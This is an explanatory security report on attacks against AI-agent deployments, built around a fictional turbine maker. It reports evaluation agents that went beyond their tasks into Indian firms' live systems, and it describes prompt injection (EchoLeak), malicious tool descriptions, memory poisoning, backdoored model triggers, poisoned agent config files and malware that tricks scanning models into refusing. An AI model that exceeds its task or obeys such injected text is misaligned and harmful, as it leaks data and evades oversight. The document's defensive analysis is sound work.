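Suppose that users discover a widely distributed malicious release after two days on average. If Varnholt waits seven days before installing new releases, it has a 3% chance of installing the malicious one before anyone discovers it. If an attacker sends a malicious version only to Varnholt, and discovery takes 60 days on average, that chance rises to 89%. Waiting therefore protects much better against broad compromises than against targeted ones. It also leaves known flaws open for a week longer, so somebody has to be able to approve urgent fixes sooner.

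**Limits on tokens** would have helped in more of these cases than any other measure, but the common advice to make tokens short-lived is not always enough. Access tokens that expired after an hour would have made little difference in the Drift case, because the thieves also had refresh tokens, which they could have exchanged for new access tokens. Some services issue a new refresh token at every use and raise an alarm if anybody presents an old one, which limits how long a thief can go unnoticed. Google also recommended shorter session limits in Salesforce.

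Accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers would probably have helped more. Larsen and colleagues list 20 internet addresses for the attackers, and 18 of them belonged to exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The rule would have blocked those 18. It fails if the intruder works from inside the supplier's servers.

A company can issue each build job its own credential, which grants access only to what the job needs and expires when the job ends. SANDCLOCK would still have stolen these credentials, but most would have expired by the time a ransomware group received them. An attacker who automatically uses credentials within minutes of stealing them could still do damage.

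**Contracts** can't stop an intruder, but they can require a supplier to report a theft within a day, name its own suppliers and delete data after a fixed time. Deletion is probably the most valuable of these because it limits how much can be stolen. If Cursor and Fireworks had kept session records for only 90 days, most of their 2025 records would have been gone by the autumn of 2026. A customer also needs a supplier's consent to test the supplier's servers, so the contract has to allow tests or give the customer access to test results. Users of free software such as Trivy usually have no contract with its developers, so they can't require any of this.

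Varnholt puts its own package server between the coding agent and the public registry. The server offers only releases at least seven days old, unless an engineer approves an exception. Each software team gets its own service account, so a malicious package in one team's build no longer reaches the others' repositories. The contractor's keys expire every quarter unless the head of IT renews them. Varnholt agrees with the firm that runs the procurement agent that Varnholt's resource-planning system will accept the agent's login only from the firm's servers. Varnholt also lowers the limit for orders without approval from €20,000 to €5,000. Its own system enforces that limit, so the limit applies even if somebody takes over the firm's servers.

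## Espionage: how data is found, gathered and taken out

An intruder at the small firm behind Varnholt's procurement agent has a way in, but still has to find valuable material such as a blade design, gather it, and move it to a place the intruder controls. This last step is called *exfiltration*. Spies took these steps long before their victims had AI agents, and a recent campaign against medical researchers shows how much patience that required.

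### UNC6508: two years inside medical research

UNC6508 is Google's name for an espionage group linked to China. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes the group's attacks on hospitals, universities and military health institutions in North America, and covers the case of one research institution in detail.

1. In September 2023 the group got into a server running REDCap, web software that medical researchers use for databases and surveys. Google could not confirm how. It did see the group probing other organisations for old REDCap versions, which administrators can leave running beside the current one.
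2. The group searched the server for database and service passwords. Three months later it installed its own malware, INFINITERED, which recorded the names and passwords people typed at login and hid them in an ordinary REDCap table. INFINITERED copied itself into every REDCap upgrade and went unnoticed for more than a year.
3. Some of the stolen credentials also worked elsewhere, and gave the group an administrator account for the institution's mail and office software.
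4. As administrator, the group created a *content compliance rule*. Companies use such rules to manage messages that contain certain words. This one, misspelt "Patroit", silently sent a blind copy of every matching message to a Gmail account.

The rule searched for nearly 150 terms, according to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*. The terms covered military strategy, foreign policy, advanced technology and medical research, and included the phone numbers and email addresses of particular people. One term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that broke out in China's Guangdong province in July 2025. Spelling mistakes in the list suggest that a person updated it by hand.

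This activity continued until November 2025. Google disabled the Gmail account and notified the victims it knew of, but Whitsell said those victims are probably only a fraction of the total. He expects the group to remain active (CyberScoop, *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected*).

In Google's account of this intrusion, the group relied on server software, reused passwords and a mail setting. The account mentions AI only as one of the subjects the group wanted to read about, and does not report that the attackers used AI or attacked an AI agent.

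Google later suspected UNC6508 of installing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, inside cloud environments it had already breached, according to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026). The victims would then pay for the computing and, as SiliconANGLE points out, the group would keep its prompts away from the monitoring that commercial model providers do. Ticong doesn't describe what the group used the model for. It may have been used to sort stolen documents, but that is a guess, and Google has not confirmed that UNC6508 was responsible.

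### What an agent changes at each stage

An agent with a retrieval store can find material by its meaning, while a keyword list finds only the terms its author thought of and spelled correctly. An intruder who steers a Varnholt engineer's assistant could therefore ask which documents explain why the new blades survive higher temperatures, without knowing the project's name or the folder structure. Mandiant (2026) warns that one poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into a channel for this kind of internal reconnaissance.

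The assistant also makes gathering easier because it can condense fifty reports into two pages, which are much easier to hide in normal traffic and save the spy's analysts some reading. But a summary may leave out or invent a number, and a coating recipe with one wrong temperature is of little use. Anyone who wants to copy a blade also needs the original geometry files. Summaries are therefore most useful for deciding what to steal, or for short secrets, such as a price Varnholt intends to offer.

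Agents change exfiltration the most. UNC6508 needed an administrator account to create its silent copies, and it took more than a year to get one. An agent usually has approved ways to send data out from its first day, because it needs them to do its job.

An attacker can reach less data through an agent than through an administrator account. The compliance rule could cover every mailbox in the organisation, but Varnholt's mail assistant runs under the login of the employee using it. An attacker who wants the coating settings therefore has to reach the assistant of someone who is allowed to read them.

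### Three conditions for a leak

An injected instruction can make an agent leak data only if the agent has access to private data, reads content that an outsider can influence, and has a channel to the outside. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three stops the leak, even if the model obeys the attacker. This rule applies only to leaks through a deceived agent, because a thief with a stolen key doesn't need the untrusted content.

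Outward channels are easy to overlook. Varnholt's assistant can send data out by opening web pages, even though it needs a person's approval to email an outside address. Opening a page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain a few dozen characters of anything the assistant has read.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, shows how such a channel can open in a product with several defences. Copilot answers questions from a customer's mail, files and chats. The attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee didn't have to open it. The attack then depended on a series of fairly small weaknesses:

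- When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, its search brought the outsider's email into the same input as internal documents.
- A filter looked for instructions addressed to an AI, but the email read as if it were addressed to its human recipient.
- Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed one way of writing them.
- The employee's browser loaded images in the answer automatically, so an image address containing company data would leave without a click.
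- The browser accepted images only from approved sites. These included Microsoft services, and one of them could pass the request on to another server.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no affected customers, so EchoLeak remains a demonstration by researchers. They found a gap in each layer of defence and wrote one email that fitted all the gaps. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would therefore understate the risk. If each of four layers failed 10% of the time, independently of the others, one attack in 10,000 would get through, but only if attackers tried at random.

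### Tools that collect what the agent knows

Employees can also install the outward channel themselves, in the form of a malicious tool. A tool normally receives only what the agent passes to it, so a malicious one has to get the agent to pass more than the job requires. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tool's name and description are enough to do this. The paper's attacker publishes a tool on a public marketplace and can test it on a copy of the victim's agent product, but never sees the victim's requests or other tools.

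Jia and colleagues trained a small model to write tool descriptions by trial and error. Each description earned a reward if a test agent chose the tool, and a larger one if the text the agent passed to the tool closely matched the user's request or earlier conversation. The successful descriptions present the tool as a sensible first step for any task and describe complete input as necessary for a correct result. They contain no obvious command.

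When the agent ran on the model used for rehearsal, it chose the tool for 92% of simulated users and passed on their requests almost word for word. The descriptions also worked on models not used in the training. GPT-5.1 chose the tool in 71% of cases when the target was the user's request and in 67% when it was the conversation history. In a test on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a set of 20 tools, the agent chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases (95% confidence interval about 15 to 31%).

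Four detectors missed 97 to 100% of the malicious descriptions. Two models trained to resist injection chose the tool 8 to 10% of the time, compared with 43% for the model they were based on, but they also got worse at using legitimate tools.

The attack still requires someone to install the malicious tool. Most of the simulated users had only three to five other tools, and the attack became less effective as that number grew. The agent also usually called the malicious tool before doing anything else, so the experiment demonstrated the theft of requests, conversations and tool lists, but not of files the agent would have opened later. At Varnholt, the theft of conversations alone could be damaging, because engineers paste parts of documents into them.

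Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, used a malicious tool to extract the contents of an agent's memory. Providers keep each user's memory separate so that nobody can request another person's records. The attack did not break that separation, because the tool collected each victim's records while working for that victim. One tool can serve many people, so its owner could collect records from all of them at once and use login tokens that identify the user to tell whose records they were.

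Many agents automatically search their memory for records similar to their latest input, including a tool's response, and the attack exploits this. The first response from the attacker's tool puts an instruction into the conversation, and later responses contain only a topic. The agent finds memories on that topic and includes them in its next call to the tool. The attacker then picks a new topic far from the records already collected. Older methods put the instruction and the topic in the same text, so the unchanging instruction pulled every search towards the same few records.

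| Test on agents with 200 stored records | Share of records taken |
|---|---|
| The victim uses the tool 200 times | 80% |
| The same, with the best older method | 30% |
| The victim uses the tool 20 times and continues each conversation | 47% |
| The victim uses it once, and an instruction stays in long-term memory | 76.5% |
| Test agents on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze | 29.5 to 67.5% |

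A filter on tool responses lowered the 80% figure to 54%, and a warning in the agent's standing instructions lowered it to 32.5%. The attack was also fairly easy to notice. In the first test the agent properly answered only 61.5% of users' questions, and the other users might have complained. Gao and colleagues built the memories from public datasets. An agent that searches its memory only when the user asks would not be vulnerable to this form of the attack.

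### A model that spies for its publisher

The attacker may have trained the model itself to leak data. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) put a *backdoor* into three open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until something triggers it. In their scenario, the attacker publishes such a model as a specialist assistant for one profession and waits for people in that profession to download it.

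The *trigger*, the condition that switches the behaviour on, is a combination of ordinary trade words, such as the names of two products that video streamers use together. When a question contains them, the model looks up the user's stored details, encodes them in the address of what appears to be a search request, and then answers the question normally. The trigger worked in 94 to 99% of cases. A company that tried out the model before buying it would probably notice nothing, because triggers of two or more words set off the behaviour in at most 0.3% of unrelated questions, and scores on a general test fell by less than 1%.

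The attacker's server can also reply with text that leads the model to ask the user for more information. This text passed the search ranking and a commonly used filter in 81 to 87% of attempts. Zhang and Pei estimate that five exchanges would reveal about 7.8 of ten personal details if the user cooperates fully, but only 0.8 if the user has a one-in-four chance of cooperating at each turn. They calculated these figures rather than measuring them, and the formula printed in the paper gives only about 5 to 6.5 details for the fully cooperative user. The evidence for the backdoor itself is much stronger than for these long conversations.

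All three of Varnholt's agents use models from an established provider, so this attack doesn't apply to them today. That could change without anyone at Varnholt noticing if the firm that runs the procurement agent switched to a cheaper downloaded model. Varnholt's contract should require the firm to ask before switching.

### AI assets as loot

Agents also create new things to steal. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports Google's finding that spies and extortion gangs increasingly sought proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. Their targets included government, military and healthcare organisations that use AI, as well as the companies that develop it.

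ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes two of the extortion cases. In one, the attackers took drug research, AI research data and a proprietary model from a healthcare organisation, then threatened to publish them. In the other, they took source code, prompts, skills, model scripts and passwords or keys from a company that generates media with AI.

The table shows what such assets would reveal at a company like Varnholt. Varnholt has no model of its own, so the entry on weights applies only if it trains one later.

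| Asset | What it reveals | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions (the *system prompt*) | What the agent may do alone and when it asks a person | Plan requests that stay below the approval limits |
| Skills | How experienced staff do a job, and which internal systems they use | Copy the method, or imitate a routine request |
| Weights of a model trained further on company data | What the model learned, sometimes including passages of that data | Run the model privately and question it without limit |
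| Retrieval store | Passages from many departments' documents, already searchable | Search them without the permissions that protected the originals |
| Conversation logs and memory | What employees are working on and unsure about, and whatever they pasted in | Choose further targets, or use keys found in the text |

Losing a system prompt would be embarrassing for Varnholt but tolerable. An attacker would learn from it that orders up to €5,000 go through without approval, which a patient supplier could work out anyway. If a company's safety depends on keeping its system prompt secret, one of its other controls is too weak. Logs deserve more protection than they usually get. Cursor's attackers found their next set of passwords in logs. A competitor that reads about a failed blade test in stolen logs will also still know about it after the company has replaced any stolen keys.

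Coding assistants' settings files are a smaller target but easier to make money from. According to SecurityBrief US, some password-stealing programs now search for these files because they may contain keys in plain text. Average prices for stolen AI accounts on underground markets have more than doubled this year.

*Distillation* means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic accuses Alibaba-affiliated operators of doing this with Claude, and Google treats it as theft of intellectual property when it happens without permission. ITmedia reports that one attempt on Google's models used more than 100 million prompts. Unauthorized distillation is a problem for companies that sell access to a model, which Varnholt doesn't do.

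### Testing controls on Varnholt's mail assistant

The detectors that failed against ContextLeak examined tool descriptions, and the filters in Zhang and Pei's tests examined search results. Neither checked what the agent was sending, so Zhang and Pei propose controls on outgoing data. An agent's web tools could reach only approved sites and send only a limited amount of data. Software would check each tool call for long coded strings or text from memory, and no single task could both read private memory and send data to any destination. Zhang and Pei didn't test these measures, but Varnholt can still work through them on paper by asking how the coating settings could leave through its assistant.

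| Way out | Control | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of web pages the assistant opens | A gateway that allows only listed sites and blocks long coded strings | Short pieces of data sent to a listed site that the attacker can watch |
| Images and links in the assistant's answers | The browser loads nothing from outside automatically | A link that the employee clicks |
| Mail to outside addresses | A person approves each message | A detail in a long draft that nobody reads closely |
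| Purchase requests passed to the procurement agent | A person approves quotation requests that use text from the engineering folders | Details that suppliers really do need |
| Forwarding and compliance rules in the mail system | A second administrator approves each new rule, and every change raises an alert | Changes by an intruder who holds both accounts |

Purchase requests are an unexpected entry in this list. The assistant can read the engineering folders but can't write to outsiders on its own, while the procurement agent can request quotations without approval. An injected instruction could make the assistant put the coating temperatures into a purchase request, and the procurement agent would then send them to a supplier whose mailbox the attacker already reads. The three conditions for a leak are split between the two agents, so a review of only one could miss the risk.

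The last entry addresses UNC6508's method. Controls on the assistant would not affect this method because the mail system sends the copies. Whitsell and colleagues recommend phishing-resistant two-step login for administrators and regular checks of compliance rules for unauthorised changes. Varnholt's IT contractor holds administrator rights, so both measures must also cover the contractor's staff.

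Information-flow control, which labels data and limits where it can go, can close most of these exits at once. Varnholt could have the harness label everything that comes from the engineering folders, and block web access and outside mail for the rest of any task that has read it. A buyer comparing a quotation with last year's contract would be unaffected, because that task never opens an engineering folder. An engineer comparing the coating settings with a standard published on the web would get an error, and would have to fetch the standard in a separate task first.

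Every copy of the labelled data, including summaries, must also keep the label. If the assistant saves an unlabelled summary of the settings to its memory or the shared retrieval store, the next agent that finds it will treat it as ordinary text. Varnholt should test this before relying on the labels. It could plant a harmless made-up phrase in an engineering document, ask for a summary, file the summary, and see whether the procurement agent can send the phrase out.

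#### Slow leaks through approved channels

Lists of allowed sites and limits on volume slow a leak down but may not stop it. Suppose a secret contains $S$ bits, each use of a channel carries $b$ bits, and somebody notices each use with probability $d$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole secret leaves unnoticed is

$$(1-d)^{S/b}.$$

In an example with invented figures, the coating settings fill 2,000 characters. If the gateway allows 50 characters of data in each web address, the attacker needs 40 requests, which take about a month of working days at two a day. If each request has a 2% chance of being noticed, the attacker has about a 45% chance of taking out all the settings unnoticed.

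A stricter gateway might let the assistant open only 16 fixed pages on a site. The assistant then can't write data into the address, but each choice of page still carries $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits to anyone who can watch the site's visitors. The same secret now takes 4,000 visits. Even if each visit has only a 0.1% chance of being noticed, the attacker would finish undetected less than 2% of the time. Restricting how much information each request can carry therefore helps more than counting requests. A count that resets daily is also easy to stay under, so Varnholt decides to add up the traffic to each outside site over three months.

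These limits work far better for large files than for small ones. Stealing 500 megabytes of blade geometry files would take ten million requests of 50 characters each, which is too many to be practical. The coating settings are just as valuable but fit on a page, so Varnholt can't rely on the limits to protect them. It moves them to a folder that the assistant's connector is blocked from opening, even for employees who may read it themselves. The process engineers have already complained that they have to search that folder by hand again.

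## Persistence: where an intruder stays and how it is removed

Stolen coating settings will go out of date when Varnholt changes the process for its next blade, so a spy who wants the new version has to break in again or leave something behind. An *implant* is anything an attacker leaves in a system to regain access or influence later, and *dwell time* is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. UNC6508 kept its access for two years with malware and a mail rule. In an agent system, a paragraph of text in the right place can have a similar effect.

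*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes the implant from the trigger that activates it, because different people can supply them, months apart, through different products. A company that deletes the email containing the trigger still has the implant. If the implant is a malicious skill, replacing the model doesn't remove it either. The table shows which common repairs an implant survives, depending on where it is stored. The entries are inferred from how the parts work, and individual products may differ.

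| Place | Restart | New passwords and keys | New model | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Survives | Survives | Survives, though the new model may ignore it | The entry, and its origin if the harness records that |
| Retrieval store | Survives | Survives | Survives, though the new model may ignore it | The document's author, date and earlier versions |
| Harness configuration | Survives, and often starts again with the harness | Survives, and may steal the new ones | Survives | A changed file, an unfamiliar program or outside address |
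| Skills and hooks | Survives | Survives, and may steal the new ones | Survives | An item missing from the inventory |
| Access grants and agent identities | Survives | Survives unless somebody revokes that particular grant | Survives | An entry in the connected system's list of grants |
| Model weights | Survives | Survives | Gone, unless the new model derives from the old one | Almost none until the trigger appears |

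### A note in memory

The harness puts stored notes back into the model's input, so an attacker who gets a note into memory once doesn't have to return. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works against a simulated email assistant that can read and search an inbox, and send, answer and forward mail.

The attacker sends the assistant one email. When the user asks the assistant to check the inbox, it reads the email and stores part of it in memory, and the user sees nothing unusual. Up to 100 ordinary sessions later, the user mentions finances, health, tax, a legal matter or an identity document, and the stored text leads the assistant to forward that message to the attacker. Das and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if every personal detail in the message reached the attacker.

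The researchers assume an attacker who knows the assistant's standing instructions, tools and type of memory, as someone might after rebuilding a public product, but who can't see the model's weights or the user's memory. A program refined the emails in rounds. In each round, one model proposed eight variants, the program ran the assistant on each, and another model scored the results and suggested improvements. The search ended after a perfect score or 40 rounds. The researchers then tested the best email on conversations with different wording and details. Each figure is based on 60 runs.

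They compared four ways of remembering. The percentages show how often the attack succeeded after 100 ordinary sessions, without any defence.

| Memory system | How it works | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Keeps past conversation in the model's input and drops the oldest text when space runs out | 100% | 60% |
| Retrieval | Splits past conversations into passages of 512 characters and fetches the eight closest to the user's message | 85% | 80% |
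| Explicit list | Saves notes through a tool and shows the model the whole list every time | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0, an open-source memory product | Has another model extract facts, reconciles them with older ones and fetches the ten closest | 80% | 85% |
| No memory | Forgets everything between sessions | 5% | 0% |

The success rate didn't decline as the number of sessions grew, but it depended on their order. Das and colleagues shuffled the sessions in 20 further trials. With the sliding window, the attack succeeded every time in 14 trials and much less often in the rest. With retrieval, the standard deviation was 43 percentage points, close to the maximum of 50 for a rate between 0 and 100%, so in most trials the implant probably worked either almost always or hardly ever.

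Emails written for GPT-5-mini also worked unchanged on the larger GPT-5, in 70% of runs with retrieval, 35% with the sliding window, 5% with the explicit list and none with Mem0. This suggests that switching to a new model won't reliably protect against text written for the old one. The test differs somewhat from a real model replacement because GPT-5 also had to store the email. A company that replaces a model usually keeps the existing memory, so the email would already be stored.

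Stored text also gets past some defences against prompt injection. According to Das and colleagues, the harness presents memory as part of the system prompt, the text that models are trained to trust most. A defence that screens tool output may check the email when it arrives but not the note made from it.

#### What the defences cost

Das and colleagues tested four defences that work on the memory itself, and measured seven kinds of ordinary task alongside attack success. They report both the plain average of the seven success rates and the harmonic mean,

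$$\frac{7}{\sum_{i=1}^{7} 1/u_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the success rate for task type $i$. The harmonic mean counts as zero if any one type of task fails completely. These are the results for retrieval memory with Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Defence | Attack success | Average usefulness | Harmonic mean | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% | None |
| Store only what the user wrote | 5% | 89% | 70% | The assistant forgets its own suggestions |
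| Store nothing after reading outside content | 5% | 71% | 0% | The assistant remembers nothing from the rest of a session that opened the inbox |
| Cut entries to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | 88% | Some notes lose their meaning |
| Label outside content and block sending | 0% | 71% | 0% | The assistant can't read the inbox and then send mail |

The average is 71% because five of the seven task types work and two fail entirely. A company that never needs those two may barely notice the defence, but for another it removes the reason for buying the assistant. Cutting entries to 80 characters was the least reliable measure, because the search found shorter attacks. With the explicit list, the 80-character limit left Gemini's 85% unchanged.

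The labelling defence is a form of information-flow control, and it provably prevents a note planted by email from making a later session send anything. A session becomes *tainted* as soon as the assistant reads outside mail or retrieves a tainted memory, and it stays tainted until it ends. Everything the assistant stores during a tainted session is also tainted, and the software blocks all sending from tainted sessions. An email can plant a note only in a session where the assistant has read that email, so the note is tainted. Any later session that retrieves the note becomes tainted too, so it cannot send anything. The proof assumes that no copy of the text ever loses its taint label.

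The policy blocks the theft but leaves the note in memory, where it can still distort a summary or a price comparison. Investigators can, however, use the label to decide which entries to examine.

These experiments used one simulated assistant and an attacker who knew the product well, so the percentages would probably be lower against a company whose set-up an outsider has to guess. Varnholt's procurement agent comes closest to the benchmark because it can send quotation requests without approval.

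The shared retrieval store has the same weakness, but it can affect more people's work. A note in one supplier's memory affects the work with that supplier, while agents could retrieve a planted document during anyone's search. Deleting the document may not remove its passages from the search index, which can keep them until someone rebuilds it. Employees can't easily check for these passages because few products let them browse the index.

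### Files that a coding agent loads

Coding agents read settings and instructions from a project's folders, sometimes before the engineer asks for anything. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) divide these files into those that run commands, those that instruct the model, those that connect it to services and those that extend the software. A *hook*, for example, is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session.

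Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, both at Google, found a skill file that told agents to send keys and settings to an outside server as "maintenance" and not tell the user. It had been available for nearly two months without any malware scanner flagging it. They also found two settings files that sent all of Claude Code's requests through an unfamiliar company's server. At least one also switched off error reports and cost warnings. Changing passwords wouldn't help against such a settings file, and changing the model might not either, because whoever runs the server can decide which model answers and what comes back.

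A project file can also start an ordinary program. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes research by the security firm Adversa AI on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. Each tool asks whether the developer trusts a folder, with "yes" as the default, and then starts the helper programs listed in the project's files. These run with the developer's permissions before the model has produced anything. An implant listed as a helper therefore starts again when the tool is restarted in that folder. Claude Code shows no dialog when it runs on a build server.

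Criminals have begun to use these hiding places. TeamPCP, the group behind the poisoned packages, has a credential stealer called DUSTMAKER. It drops files into hidden project folders such as .claude and .cursor, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's September report *From Prompting to Autonomy*, as summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Developers rarely look in these folders, and AI tools treat the files as ordinary clutter. SecurityBrief US reports that TeamPCP's malware also set up commands that run at startup or during a build, and used settings files to push assistants into running the attackers' scripts.

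According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, Google expects other groups to copy the method, and anybody can download two of TeamPCP's other programs. *Your AI agent's config is now the payload*, from the security company Tenable, describes a worm of this type that spreads through a company's repositories via its developers' own tools. If one engineer deletes a planted folder from a laptop but leaves it in the repository, the next download brings it back.

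If someone committed such a file, the repository's history shows when it appeared and under whose account. Developers often exclude hidden folders from version control, so the file may have no history. In that case, Varnholt can compare each folder with a short list of permitted agent files. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend such a list, along with automated review of any change to these files before it enters a repository. Claude Code also lets administrators set some options centrally and lock them against local changes, which Varnholt does on its build server.

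### Logins the intruder has added

Intruders can also trick an agent into giving them login access. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes a demonstration by the security firm Wiz. A file in a repository looked like project settings but was a link to where the developer's computer stores its login keys. When the developer asked the assistant to set up the project, the assistant wrote the attacker's key there. In several of the tools, the approval dialog showed only the harmless file name.

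Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but not released a fix when Wiz published its findings in July. Anthropic disputed that Claude Code had a vulnerability, arguing that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for the decision. That standard is hard to apply when the user can't see which file the edit will change.

The new key works until somebody removes it from that computer's list, whatever happens to the developer's password, the assistant or the model. The refresh tokens in the Drift case and UNC6508's mail rule had the same advantage. These implants leave fairly good evidence, because most systems can list everybody and everything with access, but it is hard to know which entries belong there. Varnholt's IT contractor has created dozens of accounts over the years, and some of the people who asked for them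 have left.

### Behaviour trained into the weights

An implant in a model's weights is harder to find than any of these. Matsuoka uses one formula for all conditional implants:

$$p(a\mid x,e,m,h)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{malicious}}(a\mid x,e,m,h) & \text{if } T(x,e,m,h)=1\\[2pt] p_{\text{benign}}(a\mid x,e,m,h) & \text{if } T(x,e,m,h)=0\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $x$ the conversation, $e$ the surroundings such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions, $m$ the memory and $h$ the state of the harness. $T$ equals 1 when the trigger is present. A backdoor in the weights builds this rule into the model. An implant in memory or configuration produces the same behaviour in a clean model through $m$, $e$ or $h$. The tool calls can look identical in both cases, so Varnholt can't tell from a log of them which part to replace.

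Anyone who trains a model can put a backdoor in it, and so can anyone who later retrains, merges or compresses it and republishes the result. An outsider may be able to add one by contaminating the training data. In experiments that Matsuoka reviews, such backdoors stayed hidden until the trigger appeared and survived some later training. Further training therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor, nor does switching to a newer version of the same model.

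A company could try to recover the trigger by testing, but there are too many possible triggers. If an attacker chose three words from 2,000 terms used in the turbine trade, there would be about 1.3 billion combinations, and testing ten a second would take over four years. Putting many terms into one question speeds this up greatly, but the trigger may also be a date, the name of a connector, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns. Matsuoka points out that a test in a chat window can't establish how the same model will behave inside a different harness.

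The researchers in these experiments planted the backdoors themselves, so their results are weak evidence of how many published models contain one. Matsuoka found no public record up to 5 August 2026 of an attack that went from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction across many agents. A model on a computer without a network connection can't send anything out, however it was trained. Varnholt, which uses an established provider's models, ranks the risk of a backdoored model below the risks to memory and configuration, where an outsider needs much less access.

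### How long intruders go unnoticed

Published dwell times cover only the intrusions that somebody discovered, so they leave out the most successful ones. Recent evidence from India suggests that the gap could be large. An advisory from CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, dated 15 October 2026, describes break-ins by AI agents. Several AI developers had told the agency that their models had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read business records, including personal data. None of the affected organisations had noticed, and the developers discovered the break-ins through their own internal reviews.

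These intruders were agents under evaluation that went beyond their assigned tasks, not targeted attackers. They used credentials and connection settings found in public code, application settings and cloud roles with too many permissions. The Indian Express, citing a senior official, names OpenAI and Anthropic as the developers. In one case, agents working with information from an American company reached an IT firm in Noida that did work for that company.

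The sample also leaves out organisations that blocked such an agent at once, since the developers would have had no access to report. It is still relevant to targeted attacks, because if agents that presumably made no effort to hide could read a company's records unnoticed, a careful spy with the same credentials should be able to do so too.

Companies need logs that reach back to the entry, or they can't tell what the intruder left. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* reports that CERT-In advises keeping logs for at least 180 days. If dwell times follow an exponential distribution with an average of $\tau$ days, the chance that logs kept for $L$ days still cover the entry at the moment of discovery is

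$$1-e^{-L/\tau}.$$

Logs kept for 180 days cover 95% of entries if the average is 60 days, but only 39% if it is a year. Varnholt expects patient attackers, so it keeps the logs of its three agents for two years and protects them the same way as the engineering folders.

### Noticing an implant at work

Malware scanners that look for known patterns often miss malicious settings or instruction files. Google sells an AI scanner, Code Insight, to address this, and ClawHub uses it to check skills. Google has a commercial interest in the tool, but the published examples are convincing. SiliconANGLE reports that attackers have already begun to work against such tools. Some malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably to make the scanning model refuse the file and skip the code below. Varnholt therefore treats a refusal as a warning sign.

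**Tracing an action to its cause.** A harness log that records the request and the text behind each action is enough to trace an ordinary injection. Tracing a dormant implant requires more, because that text may come from a note the agent stored in an earlier session. Each memory entry therefore needs a record of the session that wrote it and the content that session had read. The labels that Das and colleagues used are the simplest form of this record, showing that outside content played a part but not which content.

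A complete record of the model's input shows which passages could have caused a strange request, but not which one did. If forty passages were in the input when the procurement agent sent the request, an investigator can repeat the task on a test system, leaving out one passage at a time, and see when the request disappears. The model's answers vary, so each test needs several runs. Logs from coding tools can help with this work. Cisco Talos notes that Claude Code, Cursor and similar programs keep logs of their prompts on the machines where they run. An intruder on the machine could delete the logs, so Varnholt copies them elsewhere every hour.

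**Decoy credentials.** A decoy is a key that opens nothing and that no legitimate task has any reason to use, so any attempt to use it deserves attention. Suppose Varnholt hides five decoys among 20 real keys, and an intruder picks five of the 25 at random. The chance of avoiding every decoy is

$$\binom{20}{5}\Big/\binom{25}{5}\approx 29\%,$$

so about 71% of such intruders would set off an alarm. Decoys suit the recent attacks well, because agents tend to collect and test whatever keys they find. They do nothing against an implant that uses only the procurement agent's own login. Varnholt's coding agent might also try a decoy during ordinary work, and someone would then have to find out why.

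**Baselines of behaviour.** Software can learn what an agent normally does and report departures from it, but a rare attack is hard to find among the false alarms. Suppose the procurement agent completes 2,000 steps a day and the software wrongly flags 0.5% of them. Over 60 days, that produces 600 false alarms. An implant that acts once in that period adds at most one real alarm, and by then the staff may have stopped reading them. If an intruder was already active while the software learned the baseline, the baseline also includes the intruder's actions.

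Narrow rules work better. Varnholt has an alarm that goes off whenever a quotation request includes details of an open order with a different supplier. This should almost never happen in normal purchasing, so somebody can investigate every case.

### Removing everything in order

CERT-In describes criminals who used freely available agent frameworks against Indian organisations. It says that victims who fixed only part of the problem were attacked again within days, on a larger scale. According to Rediff's *CERT-In issues critical alert over rogue AI agents*, CERT-In advises organisations to treat a system as compromised until it is "forensically cleared" and to expect repeat attempts within days or weeks.

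A hurried repair is also likely to be partial. If an intruder left implants in six places and the team has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the team has only a 53% chance of finding all six. Rebuilding everything that could hold an implant is safer than searching for the parts that do.

| Step | What to rebuild or change | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence | Copy logs, memory, settings and mail rules to storage that no agent can change | The clean-up destroys the record of the entry |
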